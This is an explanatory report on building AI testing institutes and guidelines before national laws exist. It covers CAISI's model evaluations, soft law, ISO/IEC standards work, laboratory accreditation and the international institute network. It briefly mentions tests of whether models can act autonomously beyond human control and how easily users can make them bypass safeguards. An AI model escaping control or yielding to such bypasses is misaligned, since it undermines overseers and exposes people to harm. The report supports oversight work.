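# Building international testing bodies and guidelines for AI before national rules exist

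## What AI testing bodies do, and the case for building them before laws

An AI testing body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models, mostly large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to find out what they can do and how they tend to behave. Governments began founding such bodies in November 2023, often under the name "AI safety institute", and in 2024 ten institutes and government offices formed an international network. Most of the bodies started before their country's laws required companies to submit models for testing. The bodies check whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether it can act on its own in ways that people would struggle to control, and how easily a user can prompt it to bypass its safeguards. They also write advice on how to test, some of which may end up in standards and laws.

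Building AI testing bodies before national rules exist is unusual. Whether it is sensible depends on what a test involves and how much testers can achieve through voluntary cooperation.

### One evaluation, taken apart

An evaluation is a planned test with a stated scoring method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a small one. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US testing institute and part of the standards agency NIST. Z.ai is a Chinese company, and GLM-5.2 is an "open-weight" model, which means anyone can download the numbers that make it work.

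The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. Its items are 58 high-school competition math problems, which CAISI drew from the Stanford Math Tournament. CAISI prompted the model to give an explanation, then an exact answer, then a confidence score between 0% and 100%. It ran the downloaded model on cloud servers it controlled, in the compressed format that Z.ai seems to serve to users, and used Z.ai's recommended values for settings such as the randomness of the output. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results on other benchmarks to check that it had installed the model correctly. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and GLM-5.2 got 97.8, plus or minus 1.0.

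The 1.0 is a standard error, roughly the amount by which the score would typically vary if CAISI repeated the exercise. (A single pass through 58 questions can give 96.6% or 98.3% but nothing in between, so 97.8 is presumably an average over several passes.) That amount depends on whether the repeat uses the same questions or new ones. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced a statistical guide for evaluators in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a fixed set of questions but not on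 the larger population.

CAISI notes that scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower when the prompt left out an instruction about answer format. That difference is larger than the error bar. It is also larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five models CAISI compared, which all scored between 95.0 and 98.7 on these 58 problems. Two institutes using different prompts could therefore test the same model on the same questions without error and publish different scores.

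### Guideline, standard and law

A guideline is voluntary advice on how to run such a test. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a current example. It covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. A technical standard is usually voluntary too, but a standards body such as ISO or, in Europe, CEN and CENELEC develops it through a formal consensus procedure. A law is binding, and a court or regulator can act on a breach.

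Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, groups guidelines and private standards as soft law, meaning instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, prefer a sliding scale from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000). A rule is harder the more strictly it obliges, the more precise it is, and the more it delegates interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court.

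The scale suits AI testing because obligation and precision can easily vary independently. A guideline can specify a test down to the wording of the prompt without binding anyone. A statute can also bind every developer without specifying the test. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires makers of some general-purpose models to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations, but which tests they must run remains largely open until someone defines "state of the art".

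A law can make a voluntary document matter by referring to it. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes how the EU does this with codes of practice and with "harmonised" standards, which European standards bodies write in support of EU legislation. If a company follows the code, officials can presume that it complies with the AI Act. A company that chooses not to follow it has to spend money proving compliance by other, more burdensome means. More recently, Marchant proposed a different method for US states in *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, published in the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology. Under such a shield, a developer that follows a recognised standard gets some protection if it is sued.

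### What a tester can do without legal power

Araujo and colleagues list the lack of regulatory powers as a defining trait of the first institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank briefing, likewise says the institutes "will only guide regulation, not make it". They can still develop methods, test whatever models they can get access to, publish the results and advise ministers.

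Publishing test results can be very useful on its own. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek reported that it was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not easily have trained on. In software engineering, V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on a public benchmark (74% against 79%) and by 16 points on CAISI's private one (44% against 60%). The gap may be wider on the private benchmark partly because that test is harder. But a customer who had read only DeepSeek's report would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

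To get from many benchmarks to a single figure, CAISI borrows item response theory from research on school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the full table of results. It then rescales the abilities so that a 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, so on a task that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of solving, V4 has about one chance in four.

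CAISI needed nobody's permission for any of this because the weights were public, but testing closed models can depend on the developer's cooperation. For its GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI measured the capabilities of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. A tester without legal power can ask a developer for such a version but cannot demand it. According to Araujo and colleagues, journalists reported in 2024 that companies had failed to cooperate with the UK institute, but the institute denied this. A tester without legal power also cannot block a release when the results look bad, though it can warn the company and the government.

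Araujo and colleagues think that being part of the government helps a testing body, since a company that refuses access risks tougher enforcement later. That seems right, though the leverage depends on how credible the threat of legislation is. Among these bodies, only the EU's AI Office is also a regulator, because it enforces the AI Act.

A body without its own statute is also vulnerable to government interference. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put CAISI into law. Until Congress passes such a bill, an administration can reshape the centre more or less as it likes. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at a Commerce Department centre for AI safety, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to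 report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the centre's independence.

### The case for going first

A law can only require tests that exist. NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards, which Araujo and colleagues quote, lists measurement methods among the topics that urgently need standards, but it makes exceptions for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and tests of how AI affects people in realistic settings, which might need further work before anyone could standardise them. If a legislature had required models to pass red-teaming that year, there would have been no agreement on what the test involved.

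That version of the argument is too strong, because a government can legislate before the tests are finished, as the EU did when it passed its Act and left the methods for later. Enforcing such a law is hard, though, because inspectors have nothing to measure with. CFG argues more carefully that a government facing this much uncertainty should spend the time gathering information and building expertise, so that it can switch to binding rules quickly once it knows what to require.

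Shaffer and Pollack observe that binding commitments encourage states to bargain fiercely and at length, while non-binding instruments are easier to negotiate, intrude less on sovereignty and leave room to learn. If two testing institutes grade the same answers differently, their engineers can work out a common method. Once each country has written its own method into law, both legislatures have to act to fix the mismatch, and by then companies in both countries have spent money complying with the conflicting rules.

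Shaffer and Pollack's main thesis, however, is that states often use soft law to undercut hard law they dislike. They argue that where powerful states disagree about who gains, bargaining over soft law becomes as strategic as bargaining over a treaty. Their extended example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. If they are right, test methods are easy to agree on only while little depends on them. That is a reason to start early, but early agreement may not survive a proposal to put the methods into law.

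The case for building testing bodies before laws looks strongest when tests need revising, because guidelines are much easier to change than statutes. Marchant describes a "pacing problem", in which AI develops faster than any traditional regulatory system can follow. The UK House of Lords heard evidence in 2018 that overly specific legislation could be nearly out of date on the day it was enacted. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, all five models scored 95% or more on each of the three mathematics benchmarks, so a statute that required any of them would now mandate a test that hardly tells leading models apart. NIST, by contrast, released its guideline on automated benchmark evaluations as a draft. By the end of March 2026 it had received responses including Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which offered findings on the reliability of AI agents (systems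 that plan steps and use tools) for the next version.

### Objections, and how well the replies hold up

Voluntary testing and guidelines bind nobody. Marchant, who favours soft law, concedes that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) complained that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, since CAISI has evaluated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, but companies do still decide who can test their closed models.

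Marchant's answer is to enforce soft law indirectly. Insurers can make a risk-management programme a condition of cover, as some did for nanotechnology. Business partners can insist on certification, funders can attach conditions to grants, and the authorities can use the law on deceptive business practices. Defenders of soft law also distinguish compliance from effectiveness, a distinction that Shaffer and Pollack take from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala. Compliance means only that conduct matches a rule, while effectiveness means that the rule changed the conduct. If a binding rule requires what everyone already does, compliance is perfect but the rule has no effect. These points are fair, and indirect enforcement should work on a firm that needs insurance and the business of cautious customers. It does much less about a developer who is content to carry the risk, or to let the public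 carry it. Marchant calls soft law a second-best solution, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

Another worry is that early standards will lock in immature methods. The methods are immature. In a list of open questions about AI measurement, NIST observes that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars and that many evaluations have no relevant human baseline, so readers cannot tell whether a score is good. The reply is that without a shared guideline each company uses its own immature method, and that a guideline can at least mark what is not ready, as NIST did with red-teaming. This argument works well for guidelines but less well once a law refers to the document, because companies that have organised their compliance around it then have a reason to resist changes, even if the test is poor.

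Large firms may also dominate the drafting, since they have the most staff to send and know the models best. Araujo and colleagues report a related concern that the institutes' closeness to the leading companies could distort oversight, especially where the voluntary commitments came from the companies. They present this as a risk, not as something that has happened. Public institutes are part of the answer because they bring government-paid experts into the drafting, and open comment periods let people like the Princeton researchers contribute. How much the institutes help depends on how many staff they have. The US institute had around a dozen in 2024, which is few for scrutinizing an industry.

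The last objection, and the hardest to settle, is that soft law can serve as an excuse for delay. Marchant grants that companies and governments sometimes use it for "whitewashing", to appear to be dealing with a problem. Araujo and colleagues mention the concern that friendly, voluntary testing could reduce the appetite for effective regulation. But Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen point out in *Soft Law in International AI Governance* that governments are moving too slowly on binding international rules anyway, and they treat soft law as a way to promote cooperation in the meantime. On that view, the realistic alternative to a guideline was nothing. The House of Lords took a similar approach in 2018 when it recommended a voluntary AI code that could later provide the basis for a statute. Nobody can observe how soon governments would have legislated without their institutes, but it is possible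 to check whether the laws they did pass use what the institutes built.

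## Standards that existed before 2023 and what can be reused from them

When the first AI safety institutes opened in November 2023, standards bodies had already spent six years on AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, with one vote per country. Their joint committee on information technology set up a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. According to ISO, the American National Standards Institute serves as SC 42's secretariat, and the subcommittee had six published standards in December 2020 and about forty in mid-2026, with nearly fifty more documents in preparation.

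Very little of the material in pre-2023 standards describes a test that an institute could immediately run on a language model. More of it covers supporting matters, such as vocabulary, the company's risk process and the competence of the laboratory.

### How ISO and IEC write a standard

ISO divides the work into six stages:

1. Proposal. The committee's members vote for three months on whether the market needs the standard. A simple majority must approve, and at least five countries must offer experts.
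2. Preparation. A working group writes drafts until its experts agree. They sit as individuals and not as national delegates.
3. Committee draft. The national bodies on the committee comment and vote, over several drafts if necessary.
4. Enquiry. Every ISO member gets three months to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
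5. Approval. Members have two months for a yes-or-no vote on the final text, with the same thresholds.
6. Publication.

Each country works out its position on SC 42's drafts domestically. In India, a "mirror committee" called LITD 30 gives the national opinion, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards.

Some stages are optional. A committee can skip the committee draft, and according to Standards Norway (2024), a draft that passes the enquiry goes straight to publication unless the committee's leaders want an extra vote. Standards Norway's course booklet *Opplæringstrinn II* gives the usual duration as up to 36 months. The shortest path, directly from proposal to enquiry, takes as little as nine months.

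SC 42's document on verifying and validating AI systems has taken longer than that. It was at the pre-draft stage in July 2022 (AI Standards Hub, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 17847*) and entered the work programme that November (Genorma, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 17847*). Its number has since changed to 42119-3. The final draft went back to the committee in October 2025 (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3*, 2025), and a second final draft followed in February 2026 (ISS, *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2*). SC 42 still had not published the document in mid-2026.

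### Cihon's argument for coordinating through standards

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued that this system could coordinate AI governance across borders where national rules fell short. The paper distinguishes standards by why people follow them. A "network" standard such as Wi-Fi needs no enforcement because everyone gains by doing what everyone else does. An "enforced" standard, such as one on pollution, requires someone to check compliance, because the firm bears the cost while other people get the benefit, which tempts the firm to cheat. Most safety testing is of the enforced kind.

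Cihon then lists existing institutions that could enforce standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges members to base their product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, and a new standard can open even an old law to challenge. Governments can also write standards into purchasing contracts. The US Department of Defense cites them in its requests for proposals, copies them into the contract and later checks that the contractor has met them. Multinational companies can spread standards too. If one large market requires a standard, a company may find it cheapest to comply everywhere, which gives it a reason to lobby other governments to impose the same standard on its local rivals. After the US regulated ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, DuPont pressed for a global ban.

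Trade rules look like the weakest of these levers for AI. A 2015 WTO brochure that Cihon cites counts some 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and only six disputes. Scholars disagree about whether the agreement covers purely digital goods. It also allows exceptions for urgent problems of safety or national security, and governments tend to describe advanced AI in those terms. Standards can spread through procurement and corporate habit with only a document that a buyer can cite.

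Cihon also acknowledges that even a successful standard has limits. In 2017, firms in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. The standard spread good practice to middling firms but did not solve the larger environmental problems.

A more serious difficulty for AI safety is that ISO's procedure begins with a vote on market need. Fort (2024) observes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that ISO and IEC respond to proposals from members rather than setting their own agenda. Cihon expected market forces to produce standards close to ordinary transactions and to neglect those on fundamental research. Four research organisations, FHI, FLI, CLTC and CFI, cited this work when they warned NIST that visible demand probably understates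 the need for safety standards. Customers such as banks will pay to know whether a chatbot gives correct answers, but hardly any will pay to know whether the same model could help a stranger culture a pathogen, so demand for that testing has to come from governments.

### What the AI documents require, and their status

The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, dates from 2022 and defines the terms that SC 42's other documents rely on. Anyone writing a test guideline can easily reuse its definitions. But it predates ChatGPT, and as of mid-2026 an amendment on generative AI had finished its enquiry vote but had not been published. Some of the definitions are also too broad for the institutes' purposes. The standard defines an "AI agent" as roughly anything automated that senses its environment and acts on it to reach a goal, which covers far more than a language model using tools.

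The two main documents on risk management both date from early 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk process to AI. A company establishes the context, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats each risk, and keeps monitoring. The standard is guidance, so a company cannot be certified for following it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting and its possible harms, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response. Under "measure", a company should choose metrics for its most significant risks first, involve assessors who did not build the system, and record any risk it cannot measure. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, which would not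 affect its basic structure.

An institute could reuse either document as a framework for its results. Neither contains a test, so a company can conscientiously follow the instruction to "measure" and still use a poor benchmark.

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, was published in December 2023, a month after the first institutes appeared. Unlike the risk documents, it contains requirements that an outside auditor can check. A company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It must also consider the 38 controls in an annex and justify any it leaves out. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out how certifiers should conduct the audits, and companies are now being certified. In May 2026 the certifier BSI announced in *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification*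 (2026) that a British defence AI company had earned certification after an audit of its AI governance.

ISO/IEC 25059 deals more directly with the model itself. It extends the general quality model for software to cover qualities that matter for AI, including robustness, transparency and how far a user can control the system. It gives testers a checklist of defined properties but sets no pass mark. A revision had completed its enquiry vote by mid-2026.

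The documents with most to offer the institutes are also the least finished. This was the state of SC 42's testing work in mid-2026:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Applying general software-testing standards to AI | Published November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Early drafting |
| TS 42119-8 | Quality of text systems that work by prompts | Early drafting |
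| TR 42106 | Benchmarking the qualities of an AI system | In publication |
| TS 25223 | Quantifying uncertainty | Early drafting |
| 42007 | Designing conformity assessment schemes for AI | Enquiry draft registered |

Part 2 of the 42119 series uses the risks of an AI system to choose among the techniques in the existing software-testing standards, the 29119 series (ISO, 2025). This should help with planning and record-keeping. It helps less with scoring, because ordinary software testing compares an output with the expected one, and a chatbot prompt may have many acceptable answers. The 34-page document costs 159 Swiss francs. Fort objects to such charges on principle because a safety standard is arguably a public good. They are also a nuisance for the small evaluators and university groups that do much of the testing.

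Part 8 is closest to what the institutes do. Singapore proposed it, and IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI, with methods for benchmarking and red teaming. More than 35 national bodies were due to discuss it at SC 42's April meeting. It is not yet a finished standard, and ISO lists only a working group's draft. It builds on a voluntary starter kit that Singapore's regulator developed for testing language-model applications, so a domestic guideline has already become the basis for an international draft.

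### How a test report crosses a border

ISO/IEC 17025 is a much older standard and is not specific to AI. It sets out what makes a testing or calibration laboratory competent: impartial management, trained staff, suitable equipment, valid methods, records that would let someone repeat the work, and honest reports. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks laboratories against it.

Suppose a laboratory in South Korea measures the power consumption of a television that its maker wants to sell in the United States with the Energy Star label, the Environmental Protection Agency's mark of energy efficiency. Korean assessors first visit the laboratory and accredit it for a stated scope, meaning particular kinds of test. Senior staff from other countries' accreditation bodies evaluate the Korean accreditation body against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. They spend time at its office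 and, according to ILAC, watch its assessors examine real laboratories.

If the Korean body passes, it can sign the mutual recognition arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) started in 2001. Each signatory treats laboratories accredited by another signatory as if it had accredited them itself, so the American accreditation body gives the Korean report the same standing as a report from Ohio.

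The American regulator still has to accept the report. ILAC says that it cannot compel governments and that accreditation does not guarantee acceptance in a foreign market. The Environmental Protection Agency chose to accept such reports for Energy Star. An official told ASTM, an American standards body, that relying on the arrangement had spared the agency from writing its own laboratory criteria and overseeing laboratories itself. By then the agency had recognised 27 accreditation bodies worldwide.

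ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat* counted 121 signatories to its accreditation arrangement in October 2025, covering 122 economies and more than 114,600 laboratories. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced both ILAC and its counterpart for certifiers. Existing accreditations remain valid under the new organisation's arrangement.

None of these steps requires a physical product, and accreditation bodies already accredit laboratories that test software security. To test a language model, the Korean laboratory would need a method that its assessors could examine, and the foreign regulator would need a reason to ask for the result. ISO/IEC 17025 lets laboratories devise their own methods, so the laboratory could do this without a finished 42119-8, but a regulator will find it much easier to ask for a test if it can cite a numbered standard.

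Accreditation has also reached AI through inspection. In June 2026 ANAB (2026), an American accreditation body, announced its first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI such as robots. The laboratory belongs to the chipmaker NVIDIA and serves companies that build on NVIDIA's safety platform. It is accredited under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, which relies more on professional judgement than ISO/IEC 17025 does. ISO/IEC 17020 may therefore be easier to apply to AI while measurement remains immature.

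### A language-model test under ISO/IEC 17025

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 on 58 competition mathematics problems is a good case for applying the laboratory standard, because the problems have exact answers and the test is about as simple as language-model tests get. Three of the standard's requirements are hard to meet.

A laboratory that devises its own method must validate it by showing that it suits its intended use. The standard suggests several ways to do this, including varying the conditions, comparing results with another laboratory's and checking for bias against a known reference. CAISI did something like the first two when it examined the effect of a missing format instruction and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. A laboratory could therefore probably validate a narrow claim today, such as the share of a given set of problems that a model solves with a given prompt, but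 it could not validate a claim about general mathematical ability in the same way, because no accepted independent measure exists for comparison. Tests for dangerous capabilities are even harder to validate. To check whether a biology quiz predicts real help to an attacker, a laboratory would need evidence from realistic trials, which are expensive and sometimes unsafe to run.

**Measurement uncertainty.** The laboratory must identify what contributes to its uncertainty and evaluate it, or make a reasoned estimate where a rigorous calculation is impossible. This is quite feasible. CAISI's standard error of 1.0 point is one contribution, and the wording of the prompt can be another. Suppose that two laboratories are free to word the format instruction as they like, and that this choice can move the score anywhere within a range of 5 points, the low end of the effect that CAISI saw. If every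 value in the range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty from wording is 5/√12, or about 1.44 points. Independent contributions combine as squares:

u = √(1.00² + 1.44²) ≈ 1.75 points.

The difference between the two laboratories' scores then has an uncertainty of √2 × 1.75, or about 2.5 points. The best and worst of CAISI's five models were 3.7 points apart, so if each laboratory had tested one of them (with similar errors), the gap would be too small to mean much. Specifying the exact wording in the method reduces the uncertainty, but the result then holds only for that wording.

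**Traceability.** A shop's scales are traceable because someone calibrated them against a weight, which someone else had calibrated against a better weight, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram. ISO/IEC 17025 requires an unbroken chain of this sort. A count of correct answers needs no unit, but it means little away from its particular questions, and there is no kilogram of capability to which anyone could compare it. CAISI's scale of ability shows the problem exactly. In its formula the chance of solving a task depends only on θᵢ − δⱼ, the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Add any constant *c* to every ability and every difficulty, and

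(θᵢ + c) − (δⱼ + c) = θᵢ − δⱼ,

so every prediction stays the same. The zero is wherever CAISI chooses to put it, and so is the size of a point. A laboratory with different tasks and different models would produce its own scale, with no way to convert between the two.

If a laboratory cannot trace its results to a physical unit, the standard lets it link them to another suitable reference, such as a certified material or an agreed method that laboratories have compared among themselves. For language models, the reference could be a frozen open-weight model. Every laboratory would run the same file on the same private tasks before testing anything new, and would check its own set-up for faults if the score differed from the expected one. Sharing models and tasks would also put the laboratories' scores on a common scale. No such reference seems to have official standing yet. Keeping one useful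 would take work, because developers can train on leaked tasks and easy tasks soon become too easy for new models.

A language-model test can already meet the uncertainty requirement and, for modest claims, the validation requirement. It can meet the traceability requirement only after laboratories agree on a reference. Meeting all three involves comparing results between laboratories. ILAC notes that accredited laboratories must take part in proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same item and compare their answers. The joint tests that the institutes began in 2024 are similar, but they had no agreed right answer to compare against.

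### Where reuse fails

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence about a company's procedures. A well-run company can hold one and still release a model that writes working malware, if it assessed the risk and documented the decision. Cihon notes that process standards have the advantage that a company doesn't have to pay again for each new product, which suits a field with a new model every few months. But the certificate carries over to a new model because it doesn't assess the model, which is also why it can't show that the model is safe.

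Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory's report covers only the items it tested. This hardly matters for televisions, because factories make thousands of identical sets. But a company that serves a model over the internet can change its weights, hidden instructions or safeguards overnight and keep the same name. For an open-weight model, the laboratory can record a digital fingerprint of the file so that anyone can check whether they have the same one, though users can still modify it. For a closed model, the laboratory has to take the developer's word for which version it tested and whether customers are still getting it. Fixing this requires a duty on the developer to report changes, or access for the tester after release, however competent the laboratory is.

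Delay is another problem. If SC 42 takes three years to write a testing document, it is writing for models that do not exist yet. Fort adds that committees typically revise standards only every five years, although they can start sooner.

SC 42 has faster kinds of document, but they don't prevent delays when experts disagree. Most of the 42119 series consists of Technical Specifications, which skip the enquiry vote of all ISO members and suit subjects that are still developing. The verification document that has been in the works since 2022 is itself a Technical Specification, and it was delayed by drafting and a failed final round.

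NIST has tried to speed up the drafting of standards. In 2025 it began a pilot programme of "zero drafts", in which its staff collect comments from anyone interested, write a preliminary text and offer it to a standards body as a starting point. AI testing was one of the first topics. NIST has also published its own guideline on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, without waiting for ISO. Early drafts like these are probably the better answer to the delay in formal standard-setting, because people can use them while the formal procedure runs. But they have no formal standing in the meantime, and the harmonised standards for the AI Act still have to come through the European standards bodies.

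There is a case for giving the institutes a regular role in standards work. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies. LaRivee (2024), in *AI safety concerns transcend borders*, would avoid this by having the institutes' network advise those bodies, as NIST did with ISO and IEC on cybersecurity and privacy. Fort proposes dividing the work by subject. A small group of like-minded governments would have plenty of expertise and could agree on safety thresholds quickly, but the thresholds would have little legitimacy elsewhere. Fort considers SC 42, which has a broad membership, widely legitimate but slow and short of expertise on advanced AI, and would give it subjects that benefit from the widest participation, such as shared methods for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model).

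Fort's division seems sensible for thresholds, which depend on how much risk a country will tolerate, but it is less convincing for test methods. To accept each other's reports, Korea and Canada would need the same method even if they set different thresholds, and the recognition system that could cover those reports already uses ISO's standards. Such a method can take ISO's nine-month path only if somebody outside the committee has already written and tried it.

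## 2023 to November 2024: governments found testing institutes and try a first joint test

Governments began to build bodies that could write and try out such methods in November 2023, at an AI Safety Summit the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. Within a year, ten governments had formed a network, and three institutes had run the same tests on the same model to see whether their scores matched.

### Two agreements at Bletchley

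The summit produced two texts, each with a different group of government backers. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU backed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and calls for evaluation metrics, safety testing tools and more public-sector research capacity. It doesn't commit any government to testing a particular model.

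A smaller group, which did not include China, discussed testing on the second day. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the most advanced models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results, where they safely could, with other countries where the model would be used. They also planned to work towards shared testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

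None of this was binding, and each government would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". But *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported that seven leading developers at the summit had agreed to let the new UK AI Safety Institute test their next models before release.

The UK could move quickly because it already had a team. According to Araujo and colleagues, it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the institute in November. The US announced its own institute, the forerunner of CAISI, one day before the UK did. CSIS thought the two institutes had different purposes. The American institute was to turn NIST's risk management framework into concrete evaluation steps, and its guidance could support federal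 agencies' rule-making. The British one was to do research at the frontier and share its findings with the world.

### From paired agreements to a network

The institutes first cooperated in pairs. On 1 April 2024 the UK and the US signed a memorandum. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also share information as far as national law and their contracts allowed. Those contracts could include testing agreements with developers, such as the ones the US institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI that August.

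The US institute then opened a technical dialogue with the EU's AI Office, and the UK formed partnerships with Canada and France. Pairwise agreements become unwieldy as the number of institutes grows, since ten institutes would need 45 of them to connect every pair.

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the same eleven governments (counting the EU as one) that had agreed the Bletchley testing statement signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They pledged to promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods. Possible steps included building evaluations together, monitoring safety incidents and sharing information about what models could do. The statement described an international network only as a "shared ambition", but the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched one at the summit.

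The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, changed membership before it met. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that Germany and Italy had looked like probable members because they signed at Seoul. When the US named the members in September, Germany and Italy were included only through the EU, and Kenya had joined.

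### Ten members with very unequal capacity

The ten founding members were at different stages in autumn 2024, and two had no institute. The comparison below combines figures from CSIS and from Araujo and colleagues with two research pledges governments made at the Network's launch.

| Member | Body and host | Main role | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute, in the science and technology ministry | Research and testing | £100 million until 2030, or about £50 million a year (sources differ) | Dozens of researchers |
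| US | AI Safety Institute, in NIST | Testing and guidelines | $10 million for 2024/25 | About a dozen |
| EU | AI Office, in the European Commission | Regulation, codes of practice, testing | €46.5 million for set-up | About 50 expected in its safety unit |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Surveys, evaluation methods, standards | Unclear | Still hiring |
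| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Research and testing tools | $37 million for set-up in 2022 | Still hiring |
| South Korea | Institute in ETRI, a public research organisation | Priorities still open | $1.8 million a year for research on synthetic content | Still hiring |
| Canada | Institute announced | Evaluations | C$50 million, period unspecified | No figure |
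| France | Joint programme of two public bodies, LNE and Inria | Research and evaluation methods | Unclear | No figure |
| Australia | No institute yet | None announced | A$2.2 million a year for research on synthetic content | None |
| Kenya | No institute yet | None announced | No figure | None |

The figures in the money column are hard to compare because they mix annual budgets, set-up costs and totals over several years. The two British figures also conflict. If £100 million had to last until 2030, the institute would have roughly £15 million a year, less than a third of the £50 million a year that unnamed sources reported to CSIS. On either figure, it was probably the best-funded body that concentrated on testing. CSIS put the typical annual budget at around $10 million. The US administration had asked Congress for another $47.7 million for its institute and related work on AI research,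 standards and testing.

CSIS identified nine functions across the members and found that most planned to perform the same seven, including research, testing, building evaluation tools and publishing guidelines. CSIS saw this overlap as a strong basis for cooperation, although it was largely in work that members had planned but not yet done. Araujo and colleagues reviewed the output of the "first wave" of institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan, and sorted it into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations part of all three. By October 2024 only the UK had published substantial work on particular evaluations. The US had detailed plans, while Japan had said it would not do research and development itself and meant to use its partners' evaluations.

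The institutes' host organizations probably shaped these choices. An institute inside a standards agency, like the one in the US, can publish its methods as official guidance. One inside a university, like Singapore's, has easier access to researchers but is further from the ministries that write rules. The UK institute was part of a ministry and left standards mainly to a separate AI Standards Hub.

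### Competing designs for the Network

The Seoul statement didn't specify how the Network should make decisions or what it should produce. Several groups of researchers proposed designs before the Network's first meeting, disagreeing mostly about who should take part and how formal the arrangement should be.

Fort's paper proposes three groups of countries in which institutes could help set standards, and rates each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work and how much expertise it would have.

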